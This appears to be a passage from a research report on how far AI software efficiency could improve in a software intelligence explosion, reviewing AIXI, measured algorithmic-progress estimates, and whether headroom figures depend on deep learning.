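Proving a limit on software efficiency requires a precise definition of the task and of a correct output, which exists for sorting but not for general intelligence. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) considers narrower problems. Researchers have solved checkers, so no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. Some other problems can't be solved by any program. Yampolskiy argued that a third group will always take too long to solve exactly, if the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, and that better approximate solutions will have to come from more hardware.

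That last step doesn't follow, because a better algorithm can also improve an approximate solution, or even find exact solutions to particular cases of a very hard general problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes an attempt to find the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. No known algorithm solves every problem of this type efficiently, but in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, and by June researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. In May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years of processing on one computer, they proved that his route was the shortest. Complexity theorists mostly prove limits for the worst case, and the cases people need to solve may be much easier.

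*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, puts less weight on these limits. It argues that they may be too far away to matter, and that an AI could be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems. It also suggests that a different kind of computer, such as a quantum computer, would remove most of the limits from complexity theory. That suggestion is too optimistic, since nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest of these problems. Switching computers would also require new hardware, which a software explosion doesn't have.

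For any fixed test, a programmer could in principle write all the answers into the program, which would then pass without any training. A lower bound on the training needed to pass therefore has to restrict how much knowledge the program may contain at the start.

With such a restriction, one can count information as in the proof about sorting. If a system has to learn b bits that its program doesn't contain, it needs at least b bits of data. Suppose an AI researcher needs 1e14 bits of knowledge, one for each synapse in a brain, and each bit takes at least one operation to process. Training then needs at least 1e14 FLOP, which is 14 OOMs below the assumed run for ASARA. If 1e10 bits are enough, the minimum is 18 OOMs below that run. Both amounts of knowledge are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own. The argument would rule out a run of 1e12 FLOP, which is absurdly small, only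 if the researcher needed more than 1e12 bits.

Such a count applies only to the limit on how far computation can be reduced. To prove a limit on how far ability can rise, a theorist would first need a general measure of ability.

### AIXI and the limits of learning from data

Theorists do have one such measure, and an agent that achieves the highest possible score on it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, use this agent, called AIXI, as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence. The measure is the Legg-Hutter score, an average of how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

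score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI starts by treating every such environment as possible, with these weights. It drops or downgrades the ones that don't fit what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over those that remain. By definition, no other agent has a higher score.

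A simplified version shows why this way of learning needs so little data. Suppose a hidden program 1,000 bits long produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. The learner gives every possible program a starting weight of 2^(−length), and the weights sum to at most 1. It predicts whichever symbol is favored by programs with more total weight. Each time it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and it discards them. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the weight is left. The true program is never wrong, so it keeps its weight of 2^(−1000), and the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

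No computer can run AIXI, even in principle, because some of the programs it must consider run forever and no general method can identify all of those in advance. There are also far too many programs to try, with more than 1e301 of up to 1,000 bits. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

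AIXI is an upper reference point for how well an agent can learn from limited data with unlimited computation. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, computation is fixed and developers can generate more data. An agent that makes the best possible use of 1e28 FLOP might work completely differently from AIXI, and its score could be far below AIXI's or fairly close to it.

Even the limit on data doesn't give a number for AI research. It depends on the length of the shortest program that reproduces the relevant parts of the world, which nobody knows and no general method can calculate. That length also depends on the programming language, since a rule that takes ten bits in one language may take thousands in another. AIXI is the best agent only on average over all environments. AI research is a very small part of everything a computer could simulate, and Genewein and colleagues point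 out that a more specialised method, such as a large neural network, may do better on a particular set of tasks.

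## What measured efficiency gains show about the room left

No theorem establishes how much more efficient AI software can become, but researchers have measured its past gains. Estimates of yearly progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, and the largest recorded gain is smaller than the low end of published estimates of the room left.

### From 3 times a year to 60

The figure that most forecasters have used, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a model's parameters (N) and training data (D) count for more the later its date:

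effective N = N × exp(a × years since the reference year)

effective D = D × exp(b × years since the reference year)

The analysis treats a later model as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was. The fitted growth rates a and b imply that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell about 22,000-fold over the period. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

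The formula gives every developer the same software quality in a given year, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho concedes that this is a serious problem. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate up to 9 times lower.

Models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks, so measuring more recent progress requires a longer scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the difference between the two predicts the score. Then they related capability (C) to training computation (F):

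C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough data, and their k averaged 0.168. Among the models most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using each family's k separately gives factors of 5, 4 or 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

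*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead measures how fast the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. For each level on a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60-fold.

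Such lines often depend on very few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
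| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best software | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a fixed level | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

*MIRI's range belongs to its overall guess of 20 times for the coming year. The last two ranges are 80% intervals based on judgement.*

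The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls after somebody has reached it. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's ability with 3% of its training computation. The computation used to train the larger model usually isn't counted, and distillation doesn't take anyone past the best existing model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and tracked progress at the frontier.

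The later estimates also include some gains from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, amounted to about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress, because developers tune their models to popular tests.

Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that already exists, while the published headroom estimates concern improvement beyond current capabilities. Estimates of progress at the frontier are therefore more relevant to the headroom, even though they show slower gains and are no more precise.

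### What produced the gains

A fitted trend can't identify the inventions behind a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one component of a small modern Transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. They tested the activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input), the encoding of word order, the normalisation that keeps the network's internal numbers stable, the schedule for the size of training steps, and the optimizer that calculates those steps. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference.

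Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of language model before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. In OOMs, the combined gain was about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the room above the brain also multiplies separate gains. The same proportional reduction would lower their total of 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the 10 they settled on, but it would also lower the low end from 4 to 2.7 (own arithmetic). Their seven factors may not overlap to the same degree, but this is a measured case in which multiplying separate gains overstated the combined gain.

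Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for networks that activate only some of their parts for each word, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was 76, which is 290 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 they were trying to explain.

Their explanation for most of the difference is that some inventions save more computation in larger training runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each type. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, the curves were:

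LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is now the training computation. The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 (own arithmetic). A Transformer with the older components restored had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's, so the refinements made since 2017 help by about the same factor at every scale.

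The curves, extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, give a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. The Chinchilla rule, which replaced an earlier rule that put too much of the budget into network size, contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

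This is a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves keep their values at 1e16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still produce most of the gain under these variations, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Part of the measured progress in efficiency may be a by-product of buying more chips. A series of increasingly large Transformers with the same design appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. For small training runs of 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not get the gains that come from larger training runs.

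Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that the small-scale record may not be a limit. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected to have more computation every year. If the supply were fixed, they might look for and find different methods. That is plausible, but nobody at a leading company has had to do this yet.

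### How much of the progress is data

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the gain, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge.

Early language models trained on barely filtered web pages, while recent ones train on heavily processed and often AI-written text that targets the skills developers want. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, guesses that the older Llama 2 would beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. No benchmark tests this kind of recall, so dropping such posts from the training data looks like a pure gain in efficiency. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and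 Surge AI each have revenues of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers.

Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithmic progress is only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed. Data and scale would then have to account for most of any faster rate. Ho isn't sure that the numbers are consistent, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. But he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

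Davidson and Houlden list seven advantages over human learning, and two of them, more relevant data and better-presented data, are together worth up to 3.5 OOMs. Developers are already using both, so some of this headroom may be gone by the time they train ASARA. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pre-training data to be a one-time gain, but they think AI systems could keep producing useful tasks for post-training, so gains from those tasks may last longer.

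### The largest gains on record

The clearest long-run measure of efficiency gains at fixed performance comes from reproducing GPT-2. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or an average factor of about 2.5 per year.

| Gain | Period | Factor | OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.6 | Re-implemented models |
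| Language modelling at GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 700 | 2.8 | Training time |
| From LSTMs to the Transformers of 2023 | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 3.5 | Extrapolated experiments |
| Language models in general | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 4.3 | Fitted trend |

The published headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs is 1.4 to 3.7 times the largest of these gains, measured in OOMs, and software would have to cover all of it starting from ASARA. The most directly observed gain, for GPT-2, is less than half of the low end of that range.

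These comparisons don't put a limit on future progress. The size of a recorded gain also depends on the performance level researchers choose as a target, and GPT-2's level is now an easy one. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early methods could reach it with a little more computation. For a hard enough target, early methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of computation, so the measured gain has no upper limit.

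Davidson proposed an upward test, which would train a new model with only as much computation as an older one used. In a close example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Comparing its score with those of other GPT models gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over five years (own arithmetic). If larger models produced some of its training data, the true gain is smaller.

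On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference worth about 2.7 OOMs of effective compute with k at 0.168. Six OOMs of headroom would then allow about two more gains of that size, and 16 OOMs about six (own arithmetic). This assumes that capability keeps rising along the same line, far beyond any existing model.

### Whether an approaching ceiling would be visible

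The straight-line decline in r that Davidson and Houlden model should in principle show up in research records, but rising research effort alone isn't evidence of it. Even if r stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last, because cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) every time. As software approaches a ceiling, r falls and that factor rises.

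| Software progress from today | r | Growth in cumulative research needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 1.7 | 1.5 times |
| 3 OOMs | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| 5 OOMs | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| 8 OOMs | 0.34 | 7.7 times |

*Own arithmetic, with r at 1.7 today and a ceiling 10 OOMs away.*

A researcher needs values of r at several levels of software to see this happening. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured as logarithms. The growth rate of effort is the average of the growth rates of human researchers, computation for experiments and AI labour, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so r is 1.

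Replacing the threefold gain with Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year raises r to 2.1. Epoch's interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives an r of 0.6 to 3.6, which is almost the whole range in Davidson and Houlden's model. If the true r fell from 1.7 to 1.2 while research effort kept tripling each year, efficiency growth would slow from 6.5 to 3.7 times a year over a little more than four years (own arithmetic). Existing methods could not distinguish these two rates, since both fall well inside every range in the table of estimates above.

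Data on the inputs are also thin. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. AI labour is the hardest to track, and it is changing fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

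Growth in these inputs can hide a decline in returns. If r fell from 1.7 to 1.2 while yearly growth in research effort rose from 3x to 4.7x, software would keep improving at the same speed (own arithmetic). AI assistants could supply the additional effort without appearing in any staff count. Larger training runs can also hide the decline, because scale-dependent methods look more efficient each time the runs grow. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, measured progress would slow, and people could mistake the slowdown for a ceiling. The formula for r also overstates the true returns while efficiency growth is slowing.

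Even much better measurements would leave the ceiling's position uncertain. If r were 1.7 now and 1.2 after three OOMs of progress, a straight-line extrapolation would put the ceiling about 7 OOMs further on. With an error of only 0.1 in each measurement, it could be anywhere from 5 to 13 OOMs further on (own arithmetic).

The decline may not follow a straight line, either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a limit X at which progress within a paradigm stops. As capability x rises, research productivity falls at a rate of β/(X − x), where β sets the shape of the decline. The starting rate is 0.2 if the limit is 10 units away and β is 2, and also if the limit is 20 units away and β is 4. After three units of progress, the rates are 0.29 and 0.24 (own arithmetic), a small difference given that the second limit started twice as far away. Burtsev concludes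 that the slope of a benchmark trend is not enough to identify the process, and adds that a new architecture could move the limit.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress using their capability scale. In simulated data, detection usually took two to three months, but their method also found an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. In the real data, they found that the speed of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. A slow decline in returns would be harder to detect than a sudden jump, and one such jump could hide several years of decline.

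Progress on algorithms has slowed in older fields of computer science, and the reason is unclear. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) tracks families of algorithms for standard problems. In the 1970s, researchers created 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical optimum, or researchers may have used up the easy ideas.

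The closest thing to a direct record of research cost comes from NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's estimate, based on interviews with contributors, that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000 (own arithmetic). Repeating the estimate every year would show whether the cost is rising, though only for a small model and a fixed level of performance. AI agents on the same task found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains beyond that point, so the agents were limited by their own research ability rather than by the software.

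## Which parts of the estimates assume deep learning

The measured gains in AI efficiency all come from neural networks, but forecasters often write about a limit on AI software of any kind. Whether their figures apply that broadly depends on the evidence behind each one. The estimate of how much computation a person needs to learn comes from biology, so it does not depend on whether developers use neural networks. Most of the other figures describe deep learning and would have to be estimated again for a different method.

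### Where progress could stop

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several levels at which a self-improving AI could stop improving. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, which changing the algorithm would not remove. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game that started heavily in its opponent's favour. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems or what other agents will do.

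The limit of the algorithmic paradigm, which today means the best that any neural network could do, may be much lower, and a developer could get past it only by changing methods. Progress could also stall earlier because of shortcomings in the AI that starts the process. Ord expects an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold (the code around an unchanging model) to improve somewhat, but thinks it very unlikely to keep improving. The agent could get stuck far below the best that neural networks can do, and a developer who started with a better model might get further with the same methods. The rest of Ord's list covers chips, the resources of a solar system with only one star, and training data, which contains little of the knowledge that people can't put into words.

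Ord notes that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then picture the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If an explosion can stop earlier, two companies could end up with AIs of very different ability, even if each had made every improvement its systems could find.

Davidson and Houlden's figure for the ceiling doesn't correspond neatly to any of the ceilings on Ord's list. They describe their ceiling as "fundamental limits to the compute efficiency of AI software", which sounds like a limit on every method, but part of their evidence for where it lies is about neural networks. Progress also doesn't stall early in their model.

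### What the brain shows

The estimate based on the human brain doesn't assume deep learning, because as far as anyone knows the brain doesn't learn by gradient descent. If human learning takes 1e24 FLOP and training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, as estimated, then efficiency at that level of ability can improve by at least 4 OOMs, though perhaps not with deep learning.

The brain shows that its level of efficiency is possible, but it doesn't set a maximum or show that deep learning can reach that level. Nobody knows whether deep learning could surpass the brain or would always fall short of it, however much researchers refined it.

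The 1e24 figure depends very little on deep learning. Carlsmith's main method counts synapses and the spikes that reach them, and that count wouldn't change if deep learning turned out to be a dead end. He used artificial neural networks only to check the result. Measuring the brain in FLOP is more awkward, because brains don't perform floating-point operations. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses the same 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, but adds "to the extent that's a meaningful concept". Any comparison between a brain and a computer program requires converting brain activity into computer operations, whether or not the program is a neural network.

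Only some of the estimates of how far learning could improve beyond the brain assume deep learning. The largest of the seven gains, which comes from the brain's shortage of data, depends on the Chinchilla rule for language models. Most of the others would apply to any learner. For example, better teaching material should help regardless of the learning method, and the figure for human variation comes from comparing people with one another.

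The six gains other than the shortage of data add up to 3 to 9 OOMs (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks the Chinchilla rule has nothing to do with brains can therefore still expect a lot of room for efficiency gains beyond human learning. However, all six estimates are guesses, and being independent of deep learning doesn't make them more reliable.

### The inputs that come from neural networks

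Most of the remaining numbers in Davidson and Houlden's model come from experience with current methods.

| Input | Evidence behind it | Specific to deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP for human learning | Synapse counts and firing rates | No |
| 1e28 FLOP to train ASARA | Forecast of the largest training runs | Yes |
| 1 to 5 OOMs from the brain's shortage of data | Scaling rule for language models | Yes |
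| 3 to 9 OOMs from the other six gains | Guesses about brains, people and data | Mostly not |
| Initial speed-up of 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple model of research | Largely |
| Starting returns of 1.2 | Image classifiers, with adjustments | Largely |
| One OOM equals one year of progress | Recent growth in effective training compute | Yes |

The figure of 1e28 FLOP assumes that developers will train ASARA much as they train today's models, but with a larger training run. If a method closer to the brain's produced ASARA with 1e24 FLOP, developers would already have matched the efficiency of human learning when the explosion began.

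Another kind of learner might need a different balance between size and data than the Chinchilla rule gives, or might have nothing that corresponds to a parameter. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance for the brain could be completely different. They also argue that animals don't live long enough to get all the data they could use. That argument doesn't depend on the rule, but it can't establish whether the gain is 10-fold or 100,000-fold.

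To estimate the returns to research, Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double this figure because developers can also use better training efficiency to build more capable systems. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. They then raise the result from 2.8 to about 4 to account for post-training, and lower it to 3 because they assume that compute for experiments stops growing.

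The next correction removes gains that researchers could make only because their computing power kept growing. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of image recognition and found that it doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's method, which doesn't make this correction, gave a doubling time of 9 months. Multiplying the estimate of 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7, and a deduction for progress made before ASARA brings the final estimate to 1.2.

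Almost all of this evidence comes from machine learning. The exceptions are the productivity studies and the observation behind the last deduction, that returns fall faster in most other fields than in software. The original estimate of 1.4 is for people improving neural networks for a single task. A new method might have higher returns at first, because nobody would have made the easy improvements yet, or lower returns, because few people would understand it and existing tools might not work with it. Data on image classifiers can't show which is more likely.

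The initial speed-up also reflects how people do deep learning research today. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much ASARA would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. These answers come from a field in which people often wait for large experiments. They may not apply to a method that needs far less compute, because its developers could test ideas with much smaller experiments.

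Davidson and Houlden convert one OOM into one year of AI progress based on the recent growth of effective training compute. A "year" in their results is therefore the improvement that deep learning has recently produced in a year, from hardware and software combined.

### When a new method scales differently

A single figure for headroom makes sense only if the old and new methods gain equally from extra computation. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that this isn't true even of LSTMs and Transformers, two kinds of neural network with different scaling curves. Suppose capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, and a new method reaches ASARA's level with 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e28. At that level, it is 4 OOMs ahead. If the new method then gets the full 1e28 FLOP, and each additional OOM is worth the same to both methods, the result equals a run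 of 1e32 FLOP with the old one, so the headroom at 1e28 FLOP is also 4 OOMs. If each OOM is worth one and a half times as much to the new method, the result equals a run of 1e34 FLOP, and the headroom is 6 OOMs. If each is worth only half as much, the headroom is 2 OOMs (own arithmetic). When the gains per OOM differ, headroom also depends on the size of the training run, so a figure in OOMs needs to state the level of capability or amount of computation it applies to.

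The comparison with the brain provides only one point on the curve, roughly human ability for roughly a human lifetime of computation, so it can't determine the slope. Davidson and Houlden assume that past scaling will continue. They call this assumption arguably aggressive, since developers may have to spend a lot of computation on producing good data, but add that it could be too cautious if researchers find architectures or algorithms with "more favourable scaling properties". Their estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs includes neither possibility.

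### What the modellers exclude

An earlier model already had this restriction to current methods. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. He assumed that, with the ideas of 2020, some amount of computation would have been enough to train AI to do all of this work if experts had two to five years to experiment with it. In his model, better software therefore only lowers the amount of computation required.

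In this framework, developers reach general AI by improving and scaling up existing methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". This assumption lets Davidson represent all algorithmic progress with one number and multiply it by spending and hardware performance. His best guess was that doing all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of it, though he considered anything from about 10 to 100 million times plausible. If the methods of 2020 could never learn some of the work at any scale, no multiple would be enough, even one above that range.

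Davidson adjusted the model's output by eye to get his final forecast, partly because the model leaves out kinds of sudden progress that a small gap in effective compute can't represent. The median time from 20% to 100% was about three years in both the model's output and his forecast, but his forecast gave a 3% chance that it would take about a month or less.

Davidson and Houlden apply a similar restriction to progress after ASARA, ruling out a 30-fold acceleration over a year only "absent a major paradigm shift". By their conversion, 30 years of progress in one year would require 30 OOMs of efficiency gains, nearly twice the top of their range. They think such an acceleration would more likely come from a new paradigm, which their model leaves out. The model also excludes the possibility that deep learning stops improving soon after ASARA, so they expect it to underestimate extreme results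 in both directions.

The AI Futures Model relies even more on current systems. Earlier forecasters, including Moravec and Cotra, used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, trends in benchmark scores had become better evidence by 2025. The model therefore extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

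The older approach has a respectable record. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used it to predict general AI in the late 2020s, which many forecasters now find plausible. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, but in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Benchmarks probably give better forecasts for the next few years, but they measure what language models can do. A forecast that uses them instead of comparisons with the brain drops the input that depended least on deep learning.

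### The case for a more brain-like method

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the most powerful AI to come from outside the current paradigm. He thinks large language models will never be able to build a billion-dollar company from scratch without human help, even with better training and scaffolding. Since people can do this, some algorithm can too. He believes intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which language models lack, and that researchers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

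His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The whole design has to fit in a small genome, yet the same design, unchanged, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Dozens of theories exist about what the layers do, but none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. He therefore argues that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

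Byrnes expects such an algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the training computation that developers used for language models in 2022. PaLM's training took 2.5e24 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be 2.5e21 FLOP. If a gaming graphics card performs 1e14 FLOP/s, twenty could finish the training in about two weeks. A company with 1e21 FLOP/s of chips could fit about 35,000 such runs into a day (own arithmetic). Research limited by access to chips would then look very different from the research that Davidson and Houlden model.

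This figure is also 400 times lower than the central estimate for a human lifetime. Spread over 30 years, it implies a brain computing at 2.5e12 FLOP/s, a quarter of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes says his guess is based largely on his own opinions about which computations the brain performs, so someone can accept his argument from the cortex without accepting that number.

He expects that once the new method could do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but making it much better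 than any human took little extra work.

If Byrnes is right, the equations for a software explosion, in which each doubling helps to produce the next, describe the wrong process. Going from 1e28 to 2.5e21 FLOP would be about 22 doublings of training efficiency at once (own arithmetic), and human researchers could achieve them all. He says the takeoff would be sharp even if AI did none of the research. He also doubts that the record of efficiency gains in language models applies to brain-like AI. To the extent those gains are real, he attributes them to the models' dependence on data and computation.

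Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that arrived surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, carries a million-dollar prize, but the long search for a solution doesn't show that the solution must be complicated. These examples make a late discovery believable but not likely, and they give no reason to expect the algorithm to need as little compute as he thinks.

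One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* complained that the essay mixes fairly uncontroversial points, such as that AI is far from the limits of data and compute efficiency, with much bolder ones that rest on intuition. Another suspected that people differ from language models mainly because they have brain regions beneath the cortex, for which the models have no equivalent. If so, general AI might be a language model with added parts rather than an entirely new kind of system.

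In early 2026, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* that he no longer says language models will "plateau". He noted that chess programs have never plateaued at chess, but that doesn't make them good at everything. He still expects language models to always be weaker than the brain in some respects, especially on problems unlike anything in their training data. He also admitted that if someone had forced him to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what they can now do.

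### The case that deep learning will get far enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he describes the past ten years as a series of supposed limits that deep learning went on to overcome. He makes exceptions for continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience while in use) and data efficiency. He sees some progress on both but wouldn't be surprised if it were only a small part of what is needed to reach human level. He also thinks AI could reach human level on both in just a few years.

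People do both of these things well, so Kokotajlo's doubts about deep learning concern the same abilities that make the brain look so efficient. He is still far more optimistic about current methods than Byrnes is.

Benchmarks may not reveal a shortfall in these abilities. Ord points out that the length of the tasks an AI can complete on METR's test could in theory rise to infinity while the AI still lacked continual learning, sample efficiency or creativity, because it would only need to be perfectly reliable at the kind of task on the test. The trend that the AI Futures Model extrapolates could therefore continue even if deep learning had stalled on both of Kokotajlo's exceptions.

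Kokotajlo doubts that AI needs to learn a lot from each example, or to learn continually, to automate AI research. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and much longer tasks, might be able to do nearly all of it. If each copy learns little from an example, a company could combine the experience of every copy in use. To make up for the lack of continual learning, the company could give the system large files of notes, update the model regularly, and quickly build new training tasks. He expects new paradigms to follow soon after this automation speeds up research.

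If that is correct, the ceiling on deep learning matters much less. Deep learning would only have to produce AI researchers good enough to find its replacement, and they could then continue towards the ceiling on all methods. This would fail only if deep learning stalled before reaching that level, or if finding the next paradigm required a kind of insight that these AI researchers lacked.

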